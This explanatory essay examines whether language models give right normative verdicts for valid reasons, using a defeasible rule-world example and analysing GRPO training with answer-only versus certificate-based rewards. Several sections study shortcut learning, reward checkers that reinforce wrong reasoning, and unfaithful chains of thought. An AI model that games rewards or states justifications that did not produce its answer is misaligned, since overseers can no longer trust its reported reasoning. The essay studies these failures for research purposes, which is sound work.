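# Whether language models reach correct normative verdicts for the right reasons, and what training on proofs and falsifications adds to training on answers

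## Rules, verdicts and what a checkable justification contains

Normative questions ask what someone may, must or must not do under a body of rules, such as a statute, a contract, a hospital's policy or a moral code. People now put many of these questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The reply usually contains a verdict (the final answer, for example PERMITTED, FORBIDDEN or OBLIGATED) and a justification (the reasons the model states for that answer). A model may reach the right verdict but cite the wrong rule, and the same model may fail to reject a faulty argument for the opposite verdict.

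Researchers study this gap in small artificial rule systems, where a deterministic program, the solver, computes both the verdict and the reasons for it. They can therefore check whether a justification holds without asking a human or a second language model. They can also use the solver's output as training material, which raises the question of whether a model trained only on correct verdicts also learns the reasons, or whether it also needs to train on proofs, which show why a verdict holds, and on falsifications, which show why a wrong verdict or a bad argument fails.

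Suppose an archive has two rules. Rule r1 forbids apprentices to enter, and rule r2 permits anyone on an emergency rescue to enter. Under the archive's regulations, r2 overrides r1 when they conflict. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. May she enter?

Alice may enter the archive, so a model that answers PERMITTED has the right verdict, but its justification may still be invalid. "Both rules apply to Alice, and r2 overrides r1" supports the verdict under the archive's rules. "Apprentices may enter the archive" does not, although it leads to the same answer. Even a model that writes the valid justification may not have used it to reach the verdict. Perhaps the word "emergency" was enough to make PERMITTED the most likely output, and the model added the justification afterwards. A solver can check whether the verdict is right and whether the stated justification is valid, but not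 whether that justification produced the verdict.

### Rules with exceptions

From "Alice is an apprentice" and the archive's rule r1, it is reasonable to conclude that she must stay out, but that conclusion no longer holds once we learn that she is on a rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. Defeasible consequence is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove a conclusion, whereas deductive consequence, as in geometry, is monotonic.

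Philosophers noticed the pattern in ethics and law well before computer scientists formalised it. In 1930, W. D. Ross described prima facie obligations, which give good but defeasible grounds for thinking that one ought to do something. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a claim to have a contract can fail in exceptional circumstances even when the standard definition of a contract is met. John Pollock later distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand. In the archive example, r2 rebuts r1 because it supports the opposite answer about entry. A notice suspending r1 for the afternoon would only undercut r1, because it would lift the ban without granting Alice a permission.

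A programmer can write either kind of exception into a rule system. *Law and Logic* (Prakken and Sartor, 2015), a review of how logicians model legal reasoning, illustrates the options with a contract. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract, unless the person who accepted was insane. One encoding adds the condition "unless there is an exception" to the general rule, and a further rule makes insanity an exception. Another leaves the general rule unchanged, adds a second rule that insanity means no binding contract, and gives the second rule priority. The archive uses the priority method, which keeps the general rule short however many exceptions accumulate and makes the relation between rule and exception a separate item that someone can inspect, delete or dispute.

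In law, priority between conflicting rules usually depends on the rank of the body that made each rule, how recent the rule is and how specific it is. Prakken and Sartor describe a later regulation that exempts certain "good" derivatives from a tax on all derivatives. The exemption is both more recent and more specific, so it takes priority on both criteria. In other cases recency and specificity favour different rules, and lawyers argue about which criterion should prevail. Some logics therefore treat priorities as conclusions that one must argue for. The rule systems in the training experiments mostly supply the priorities as given.

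### The rule world and its solver

NormWorlds-CF, an environment for training and testing language models on normative questions, packages each case as a rule world. A rule world is a small, fully specified case with four components:

w = (F, R, P, q)

F is the set of facts, R the set of rules, P the set of priorities between rules, and q the query. For the archive, F contains "Alice is an apprentice" and "Alice is on an emergency rescue"; R contains r1 and r2; P contains only r2 > r1; and q is about the status of Alice's entry.

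Legal logic uses similar formats. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in Defeasible Deontic Logic ("deontic" means concerning obligation and permission). A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a binary relation that determines which rules prevail over others. A strict rule always yields its conclusion when its conditions hold, while a defeasible rule does so unless an applicable conflicting rule outranks it. Both r1 and r2 are defeasible, although nothing in the archive outranks r2.

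The solver works through a rule world in a fixed order.

1. It derives facts until it reaches a fixed point, the stage at which another pass through the rules adds nothing new.
2. It selects the applicable rules, those whose conditions all appear among the facts.
3. It looks for conflicts, which are pairs of applicable rules with incompatible conclusions.
4. It applies the priorities to each conflict and marks the lower-ranked rule as defeated.
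5. It reads off the verdict and extracts the certificates, the records of why the verdict holds and why a rival claim fails.

The archive example needs no derivation because F already contains both relevant facts. Suppose instead that F contained only "Alice has come to free a trapped colleague" and R contained a further rule classing that as an emergency rescue. The first pass would then add the rescue to the facts, the second would add nothing, and the solver would go to its next step. Legal systems contain many such classifying rules. Prakken and Sartor note that many norms only establish a status, such as ownership, from which duties and permissions then follow.

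With the facts complete, r1 applies because Alice is an apprentice, and r2 applies because she is on a rescue. The rules conflict because the same entry cannot be both forbidden and permitted. In standard deontic logic, forbidding an action imposes an obligation to refrain from it, and an action is permitted exactly when there is no such obligation. The solver finds r2 > r1 in P, marks r1 as defeated and returns PERMITTED.

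Small changes to the case show what each component contributes.

| Change to the archive case | Applicable rules | Verdict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r1, r2 | PERMITTED | r2 defeats r1 |
| Delete the priority | r1, r2 | CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED | Neither rule outranks the other |
| Delete the emergency | r1 | FORBIDDEN | r1, unopposed |
| Add that Alice's coat is green | r1, r2 | PERMITTED | r2 defeats r1 |
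| Delete Alice's apprenticeship | r2 | PERMITTED | r2, unopposed |

Without the priority, two rules apply and the solver has no basis for choosing between them, so it returns CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED. A human reader might well supply the missing priority from common sense, reasoning that rescues matter more than access policies. The solver does not add priorities, and a model that adds one is answering a different question from the one in the rule world.

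In the last row, deleting the apprenticeship leaves the verdict the same but changes the reason for it, because r2 now has nothing to defeat. Someone who compares only verdicts would miss this change. NormWorlds-CF systematically generates four families of edits of this general kind to test whether a model can tell what should change and what should stay fixed.

### Proof certificates and falsification certificates

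A proof certificate is a machine-checkable record of the deciding rules, the defeated rules and the facts that support the verdict. For the archive it contains, in words:

- verdict: PERMITTED
- deciding rule: r2
- defeated rule: r1, by the priority r2 > r1
- supporting facts: Alice is an apprentice; Alice is on an emergency rescue

A program can compare a model's certificate with the solver's item by item and find errors that the verdict doesn't show. A model that assumes apprentices may enter will have no correct rule to list as the deciding one. A model that has overlooked r1 will name r2 correctly but leave the defeated rule blank, which is wrong here, though it would be right for the last row of the table. A model may also cite a fact that isn't in the case.

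A falsification certificate runs in the other direction. It starts from a claim that is wrong and records what is wrong with it. Suppose someone argues: "Entry is FORBIDDEN, because r1 bars apprentices and Alice is one." Every factual statement in that argument is true, and r1 does bar apprentices. The falsification certificate contains:

- rejected claim: FORBIDDEN, on the strength of r1
- error: the argument relies on a defeated rule
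- wrong rule: r1
- counter-rule: r2
- evidence: Alice is on an emergency rescue, and r2 > r1

Two types of error are relying on a defeated rule and ignoring an unresolved conflict. In the version of the archive without the priority, the argument "r2 applies, so entry is PERMITTED" makes the second error. The evidence against it is that r1 also applies and P gives neither rule priority over the other. A third type is accepting an invalid certificate. For example, a reviewer might approve a purported proof that names r1 as the deciding rule for PERMITTED because the verdict is right.

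Writing a falsification is a different task from writing a proof, even though the two can draw on the same facts. The proof certificate for the archive, for example, already mentions r1, r2 and the priority between them. Proving a verdict requires finding the winning argument, while falsifying a claim requires examining a losing argument closely enough to find its fault. That fault depends on the argument: FORBIDDEN can be wrong because r2 overrides r1, or because no applicable rule supports it. In experiments with NormWorlds-CF, models trained on verdicts and proofs did not produce complete falsification certificates without further training.

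A falsification certificate counts as correct only if every part of it is correct, so a model that identifies the defeated rule but cites the wrong evidence scores zero. This makes it hard to succeed by luck, but a model that partly identifies the error can get the same zero as one that misses it entirely. Scoring each field separately helps to distinguish the two.

A falsification certificate is easy to confuse with a countermodel, which is a possible situation in which an argument's premises hold and its conclusion fails. Logicians use countermodels to show that arguments are invalid. Consider the argument "Alice has an obligation to stay out; therefore Alice stays out." In the usual semantics of deontic logic, an action is obligatory in a world if it takes place in every world that is ideal relative to that one. A countermodel to this argument needs only two worlds. Alice is inside the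 archive in world a and outside it in world b, and b is the only ideal world relative to each of them. In a, Alice therefore has an obligation to stay out but violates it by being inside, so the argument is invalid.

*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026), which tests whether language models follow the specifications of modal logics (the logics of necessity, obligation and the like), uses countermodels of about this size. In its balanced core set, every invalid inference has a countermodel of two or three worlds, checked by an independent evaluator. Failure to prove validity never counts as proof of invalidity in the study, because a theorem prover may fail either because no proof exists or because it ran out of time. A countermodel proves that the inference is invalid. Two automated provers agreed on 136 of the 160 valid inferences, and the other 24 rest on one proof each.

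A countermodel can show that a conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone, but when the rules are defeasible, it does not show which verdict the rules in force support. The argument "Alice is an apprentice, so she may not enter" has a countermodel in which Alice is an apprentice but may enter because there is a rescue. If that possibility were enough to refute the argument, r1 could never support anything, since every rule with exceptions has countermodels of this sort. The argument fails in Alice's case because the facts of her case include a rescue and r2 outranks r1. A falsification certificate therefore has to refer to the actual rule world and the priority that applies in it.

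### Valid justifications and faithful ones

All these checks compare a model's output with the rules, without using any information about the model's internals. A justification is valid if it supports the verdict under the given rules, and faithful if it reflects what caused the model to give the verdict.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse the faithfulness of chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. They treat faithfulness as a causal property with four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so replacing one with its negation should change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, which means it discloses all the critical causes of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation. It must also be sound by the standards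 of its domain, whether logical or legal.

Soundness fits awkwardly in this list. Barez and colleagues count the four requirements as jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. For normative questions, it is better to treat soundness separately. Suppose a model writes "emergencies always override every other rule, so Alice may enter", and this principle does drive its answers. The justification is faithful but invalid, because the archive's rules contain no such principle, and the model will give a wrong verdict once someone deletes the priority. If another model answers PERMITTED on seeing the word "emergency" and then writes a correct account of r2 defeating r1, its justification is valid but unfaithful.

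A solver would correctly accept the second model's certificate as valid and reject the first's, but testing faithfulness requires an intervention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which information passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which it bypasses the written reasoning. Even when bypassed, the written reasoning may look plausible and correlate with the answer. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that stated reasoning often fails tests of this kind, so without such a test, a valid certificate should not count as a report of how the model reached its verdict.

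### Why a right verdict is weak evidence

In school mathematics, a right answer is fairly strong evidence that the student reasoned correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models after initial training on vast amounts of text, uses the example of adding all the prime numbers below 20, which makes 77. A student who writes 77 has very probably added the right numbers, because there are so many other numbers they could have written.

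Normative verdicts come from a short list. With four possible labels, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight random guesses is right about 90% of the time. If the answer were a whole number from 1 to 1,000, eight different guesses would include it 0.8% of the time.

Shortcuts are a bigger worry than blind guessing because they score much higher. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) contrasts reasoning that tracks structures which hold across contexts with reasoning that follows spurious cues, such as applying a fixed formula whenever the word "average" appears. In the archive, a rescue can serve as such a cue. The policy "answer PERMITTED if the facts include a rescue, and FORBIDDEN otherwise" ignores Alice's apprenticeship and all priorities, yet it gives the right verdict in four of the five rows of the table above. It fails only in the case with the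 missing priority, so it would score close to perfect on a test set with few such cases.

A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when other methods often produce it too. Suppose that half of a model's answers come from sound reasoning, which is always right, and half from blind guesses among a thousand numbers. Then 99.9% of the right answers come from sound reasoning. The figure falls to 80% if the guesses are among four labels, and to 56% if the model instead uses a cue that works four times out of five. The even split is arbitrary, but the order of the three figures does not depend on it.

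Certificates restore some of the lost information, since there are many more ways to fill one in wrongly than there are wrong verdicts. The rescue policy doesn't determine whether to list r1 as defeated, and the right entry differs between the first and last rows of the table. But a model can also learn shortcuts to certificates. If every training case with a rescue also included an apprentice, "r2 defeats r1" would be as safe a guess as PERMITTED. Certificates make it harder to succeed with a shortcut, and how much harder depends on how much the cases vary.

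### How answers and certificates become training signals

One of the two main ways developers can use a solver's output for training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model receives questions with target outputs and its parameters shift to make those targets more probable. In answer-only training, the target for the archive case is the single word PERMITTED. A richer target adds the proof certificate, and separate exercises can present a wrong claim with a falsification certificate as the target. Answer-only fine-tuning does not push the model towards any particular account of r1 and r2, and whether the model acquires one anyway is an empirical question.

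In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a reward determines which of them become more probable. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with a checking function that, in the simplest form, returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Lambert describes sampling several answers to each question, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this over the same questions. Fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while this kind of training may make hundreds or thousands. For mathematics, the checking function often just extracts the final number from the response, in Lambert's words "regardless of how the model arrived at it". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that verifiable rewards are less noisy than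 human judgments but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

Most of the relevant experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each question the model samples a group of G outputs, and the checker gives each output i a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, which measures how much better it did than its group:

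A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable. To keep the steps small, GRPO takes the ratio ρ_i between the output's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that produced it, and maximises the group's average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

where "clip" holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1, so that the model gains nothing by moving further in one step. The standard version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

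Suppose the model samples four answers to the archive question. The first is PERMITTED, with a correct explanation that r2 defeats r1. The second is PERMITTED "because apprentices may enter". The third is PERMITTED with no reason, and the fourth is FORBIDDEN. If the checker checks only the verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first three answers each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth about −1.73. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output, so it reinforces the false statement that apprentices may enter as much as the correct explanation of the priority.

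If the checker instead rewards only a correct verdict with a correct proof certificate, the same four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer then gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The training method is the same, but two answers that the verdict checker reinforced have become less probable.

The stricter reward can leave a model with nothing to learn from. When every output in a group scores the same, whether all 0 or all 1, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Exact certificates are hard to produce, so early in training, many groups may score all zeros. Some researchers therefore give partial credit for parts of a certificate, and the choice between strict and partial rewards affects what the model learns.

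Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a distortion, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all or nearly no outputs succeed. A correct output has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only one right out of eight, but 1 if four are right. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division, which changes these advantages to 0.875 and 0.5. He also points out that removing the extra weight has a drawback, since the model may have the most to learn from a rare success on a hard question.

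### What a solver guarantees

Given the same rule world, a deterministic solver always returns the same verdict and certificates. If its program is free of errors, they are correct relative to the encoded facts, rules and priorities. That is a strong guarantee by the standards of this field, where the alternative is often a second language model, but the solver cannot establish that the encoding itself is adequate. Prakken and Sartor state that in law, once people agree that one set of formulas adequately represents the law and another adequately represents the facts, finding the legal result is a matter of checking what follows from the two together.

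Even a simple ambiguity can make the encoding go wrong. Prakken and Sartor discuss the provision "Persons having a degree in economics and in law can apply to the post." It can mean that applicants need both degrees or that either one is enough. A solver will process either formula, and for an applicant with only a law degree, the two formulas will produce opposite verdicts, each with a valid certificate.

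The general words of a rule also have to be applied to particular cases. Someone must decide whether it counts as an emergency rescue if Alice goes in to save a burning manuscript, or whether she is still an apprentice on the day after her final examination. In a rule world, the facts include the answers, but in real disputes the parties often disagree about them. Prakken and Sartor regard this as the real challenge for any view of law as a set of axioms. They say that statutory exceptions and hierarchies usually give clear outcomes, and that conflict arises more often over how to interpret the rules. The axiomatic approach is still useful. In decisions on social benefits, rule-based systems have greatly reduced two major sources of error: officials' incomplete knowledge of the regulations and their difficulty with complicated conditions. But this success depends on people having settled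 the interpretation beforehand.

The solver also doesn't check whether the rules are just. If the archive's regulations put r1 above r2, it would return FORBIDDEN and certify that the apprentice must leave the trapped colleague where he is. A model that reproduced this certificate would have reasoned correctly about a bad rule. In law, there are institutions that can change such rules or decline to apply them. In ethics, philosophers dispute whether a suitable list of rules and priorities exists at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Dancy holds that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that an act would give pleasure is normally a reason to do it, but is a reason against it when the pleasure is that of people who enjoy the suffering of others. Dancy denies that general principles guide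 practical reasoning at all. John Horty replies that to the extent that they do, the reasoning must be defeasible, and defenders of defeasible logic think it can keep a place for general rules even if Dancy is right about how reasons behave. On their view, a rule world is a fair small-scale model of moral reasoning, though someone still has to decide what goes into P.

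## What learning theory predicts when only answers are supervised

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of archive cases, supervising only its verdicts. The names vary, some apprentices are on a rescue and others aren't, and many cases contain irrelevant details, but r2 always outranks r1. At least three accounts fit the training data perfectly: the actual rules with their priority, the rescue cue (PERMITTED if there is a rescue, otherwise FORBIDDEN), and a general principle that permissions override prohibitions.

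| Rule world | Actual rules | Rescue cue | Permissions always win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice on a rescue | PERMITTED | PERMITTED | PERMITTED |
| Apprentice, no rescue | FORBIDDEN | FORBIDDEN | FORBIDDEN |
| Rescue, priority deleted | CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED | PERMITTED | PERMITTED |
| Rescue, priority reversed | FORBIDDEN | PERMITTED | PERMITTED |
| Rescue, r2 deleted | FORBIDDEN | PERMITTED | FORBIDDEN |

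Only the top two rows occur in training, and all three accounts agree on them, so a million more cases of the same two kinds would not distinguish the accounts. The verdicts do not identify the rule structure, because other hypotheses would have produced the same data. Which account the model ends up with depends on which was easier for it to learn or more likely before training began.

Research on neurosymbolic systems calls this problem a reasoning shortcut. In these systems, a neural network extracts concepts from an input and a fixed logic program computes the label from those concepts. For Alice's case, the network would output whether r1 and r2 apply, and the program would compute the verdict. If the network marks r1 as applicable whenever there is a rescue, every verdict is correct, since r2 wins whether or not r1 applies. But the network is wrong about r1 for every rescuer who isn't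 an apprentice. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of such shortcuts, even infinite data cannot identify the true assignment of concepts when several fit the labels.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that checks whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended assignment. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method completes it in polynomial time on every instance. In favourable cases, a logarithmic number of extra concept labels removes the ambiguity, but in the worst case someone has to label every ambiguous position. For the archive network, the single label "r1 does not apply to this rescuer" is enough to expose the fault, and a proof certificate supplies labels of this kind with every case.

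Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, concludes that outcome supervision "cannot identify normative structure quality". The argument rests on a "scarcity inversion", in which the hard part is the structure behind the answer, whereas in contest mathematics it is the answer itself. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because what verdicts can identify depends on the training cases. If the training set included the lower three rows of the table, the verdicts alone would rule out both the cue and the general principle. Verdicts still cannot settle the parts of a certificate that never affect the verdict, such as whether r1 belongs on the list of defeated rules when the rescuer is a visitor.

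### When rewarding answers favours correct reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes out its reasoning before its answer, and good reasoning may lead to the correct answer more often than bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO can exploit this difference even when the reward depends only on the answer.

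Let p be the share of outputs whose reasoning is correct, which Wen and colleagues define as logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that an output with correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an output with incorrect reasoning. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so in a large group the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and, because the reward is always 0 or 1, its variance is σ² = μ(1 − μ). Since GRPO's advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by σ, the expected advantages are

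correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

and the gap between them is (α − β)/σ. If α exceeds β, correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one, so the average update makes correct reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues call the condition α > β "logical coherence" and argue that pre-training on vast amounts of text usually secures it.

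The size of the gap matters as well as its sign. The figures below are illustrative and assume that 30% of outputs contain correct reasoning and that α is 0.95.

| β | Mean reward μ | σ | Gap in advantage | Share of rewarded outputs with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.03 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 69% |

Mathematics problems with integer answers resemble the top row, and normative verdicts are closer to the other two. Guessing among four labels gives a β of 0.25, and a cue that works four times out of five gives 0.8. When β is 0.9, the theorem still holds, but more than two thirds of the outputs that GRPO reinforces contain incorrect reasoning. The signal is also weak, since it takes more than a hundred sampled answers for the difference between success rates of 0.95 and 0.9 to equal its standard error. The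 rewards in a single group of 16 are therefore mostly noise in this respect, but over many groups the noise averages out and the small difference remains.

If the priority never changes in training, the rescue cue always gives the right answer, so β is 1 for a model whose only incorrect reasoning is to follow the cue. Correct reasoning takes more steps, and a model that sometimes makes a mistake in one of them might have an α of 0.95. The gap is then −0.41, and GRPO's small push is toward the cue rather than correct reasoning.

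Averaging over all incorrect reasoning can also conceal a shortcut. Suppose 30% of outputs reason correctly and succeed 95% of the time, 20% use the cue and always succeed, and 50% guess and succeed half the time. Incorrect reasoning as a whole succeeds 64% of the time (β = 0.64), well below 95%, so the theorem applies. The expected advantages are +0.49 for correct reasoning, +0.60 for the cue and −0.53 for guessing. Incorrect reasoning becomes rarer overall only because guessing does, while use of the cue grows faster than correct reasoning. As the guesses disappear, β rises towards 1 and the theorem's condition eventually fails.

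Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious correlations weaken. That is plausible in mathematics, but there is no reason to expect it when training on an archive whose priority never changes. They acknowledge that GRPO can reinforce a bias from pre-training if it happens to produce right answers, and they suggest human feedback or guidance from other sources of reasoning as remedies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward checkers, states that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives".

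*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same formula by studying noisy checkers. It describes a checker by Youden's index J, the rate at which it accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, and finds an advantage gap of J/σ. If we treat the verdict check as a crude test for correct reasoning, J is α − β. Training should gradually eliminate bad outputs that the checker accepts if J is positive, but it favors bad outputs instead if J is negative.

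*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on programs, using test suites that passed some faulty code but were still informative on average. As the theory predicts, the faulty programs that passed did not come to dominate the output. But their share fell in only one of the three settings and stayed flat in the other two, and a follow-up with twice as much training also found no decline. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance. A checker can therefore have a J well above zero overall and still be unreliable on a predictable subset of tasks. For a normative task, the cases where a popular cue coincides with the verdict would be such a subset.

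Wen and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions and used a smaller model to grade its reasoning. Among outputs with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps of training, as their theorem predicts. But after 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier training questions was right, while a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Those questions then provided little training signal, because GRPO gives zero advantage when all responses to a question get the same reward. The questions had integer answers, so β was presumably low. On a task with four labels and a good cue, a model could reach the same point sooner, with more of its reasoning still flawed.

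### How much the intermediate steps are worth

Even if the training cases vary enough for the answers to determine the right rule, showing the steps may reduce the number of cases a learner needs. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study this in a simplified model of text generation. An unknown function reads a string of bits and outputs the next bit. Applying it T times produces a chain of T bits, and the last one is the answer. One learner sees prompts with full chains, and another sees prompts with only the answers. Both are tested only on predicting the final bit for a new prompt, not on the steps that lead to it.

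When training examples include the full chain, the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on T, as long as the unknown function comes from a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. When examples include only answers, the number needed can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class. Joshi and colleagues had already shown that linear growth is the worst case.

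An example from the proof shows where the saving comes from. Each function in the class has a hidden sequence of bits. It outputs the next bit when given any opening stretch of that sequence, and 0 when given anything else. Suppose the hidden sequence begins 000 and T is 3. Three steps lead from the prompt 0 to the fourth hidden bit, from 00 to the fifth, and from 000 to the sixth. These bits can take any values, so a learner who sees only answers needs examples from all three prompts. The full chain from 000 consists of the fourth, fifth and sixth bits, so one worked example gives all three answers, and if T were 100, one could give a hundred.

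For the archive this saving would be modest, because the solver needs only a few steps. It matters more for statutes in which one classification feeds into another many times. Hanneke and colleagues also assume a single correct output for each prompt. That suits verdicts, and their motivating case is yes/no questions, but it suits free-form justifications less well, since several may be valid. Their proof also shows that a learner trained on full chains can reproduce the entire chain, even though the test doesn't require it. This side result is more relevant to certificates, which have a fixed format, than the paper's main result.

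Besides the length of the chain, another source of advantage is how well the steps separate hypotheses that mostly agree on answers. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure this in *CoT Information*. For two hypotheses, the CoT information is the negative logarithm of the probability that both their steps and their answers match on a random input. Suppose the rescue cue gives a wrong verdict only in cases without a priority, which make up 1% of training cases. Suppose also that a model using the cue always writes "r2 defeats r1", which makes its certificate wrong in 40% of cases. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case that exposes the cue then requires about 300 verdicts but only 6 certificates.

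Altabaa and colleagues prove that the number of worked examples needed scales with the inverse of this quantity for the competing hypothesis that is hardest to rule out. They also prove a corresponding lower bound, which shows that with too few examples there is a definite chance that some hypothesis with a sizeable error rate agrees with the truth on every step and answer in the sample.

In their simulations, the benefit varied widely between tasks. One task was to learn a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as it reads a string of ten symbols and then accepts or rejects it. Seeing the states as well as the outcome was predicted to make each example about 600 times as valuable, and the measured gain was between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. In a second task, built from repeated linear thresholds, the predicted gain was sixfold and the measured gain about fivefold.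 Training on steps unrelated to the answer brings no gain. Training on steps can even do harm when the learner can fit the answers but not the steps, because minimising errors on the steps then guarantees nothing about the answers. This could happen with a small model that cannot manage the certificate format.

Real language models sample each token at random, so even a full chain is a noisy record of the underlying rule. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the comparison to this setting. For a simple rule that looks back at the last d tokens and runs for d² steps, learning to within an error ε takes roughly d/ε full chains but d²/ε answers. When d is 100, learning from answers therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples. Full chains also allow learning in polynomial time, while no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class of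 rules from answers alone, assuming that it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples. The answers may therefore contain enough information to determine the rule even though there is no practical way to extract it.

### The case for rewarding outcomes alone

Step-by-step labels are expensive when people have to write them, so it would be useful if supervising outcomes were enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that it nearly is, in principle. They compare two datasets of complete reasoning paths, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the total reward for each path. Under standard conditions, learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps.

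The proof turns totals into step rewards. The learner looks for a reward function over individual steps whose sums best match the observed totals, much as one could work out the price of each item from enough supermarket receipts. It then applies any method designed for step rewards. The error this adds is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

up to a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps, n the number of paths and C a coverage coefficient. C is the largest ratio between how often a new policy would take some step and how often that step occurs in the data. Jia and colleagues infer that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the fault probably lies with the algorithms.

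This does not contradict Hanneke and colleagues, because their answer-only learner never sees the steps. Here both learners see the steps, and the only difference is that one doesn't see the grades. Linear growth in the length of the chain is also within a polynomial factor.

The result applies less to justifications than it might seem to, because it assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. If the total is 1 for a right verdict, giving full credit for writing that verdict and none for any earlier step always fits. A learner can recover these rewards and become very good at verdicts without any pressure to get r1 and r2 right. Rewards for the validity of each step would create that pressure, but they don't add up to the reward for the verdict, since PERMITTED is right even though the step "Apprentices may enter the archive" is false.

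The coverage condition can fail too. If the model's outputs never use the priority, C is infinite for any policy that does, and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO learns from outputs that the model generates during training. For that online setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome feedback and step feedback can be exponential, but it also gives an efficient outcome-based algorithm for problems that meet a separate coverage condition.

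Fan, Cong and colleagues make the most direct case that outcome rewards can teach a model to judge reasons (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their model is given a problem and a proposed solution. It writes out its reasoning, marks each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and then labels the whole solution correct or incorrect. GRPO rewards only this last label. They expect this to reinforce careful checking, because a model that finds the faulty step will judge the solution correctly more often.

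They support the idea with a lower bound on how much the written thought reveals about the validity of the steps, beyond what the model's initial reading of the input already contains:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome | input) − H_b(error) − H(outcome | steps, input)

Here H(outcome | input) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after that initial reading, and H_b(error) is the binary entropy of the model's final error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were valid. If the outcome seems equally likely to go either way on first reading, the error rate is 5% and the last term is 0.1 bits, then the thought must carry at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits about the steps. If a cue in the input already predicts the outcome 90% of the time, this guaranteed minimum drops to 0.08 bits, and at 95% there is no guarantee.

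After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. The improvement depended on written reasoning, since a related model gained 13.9 points with it and 0.7 when it had to output the labels directly.

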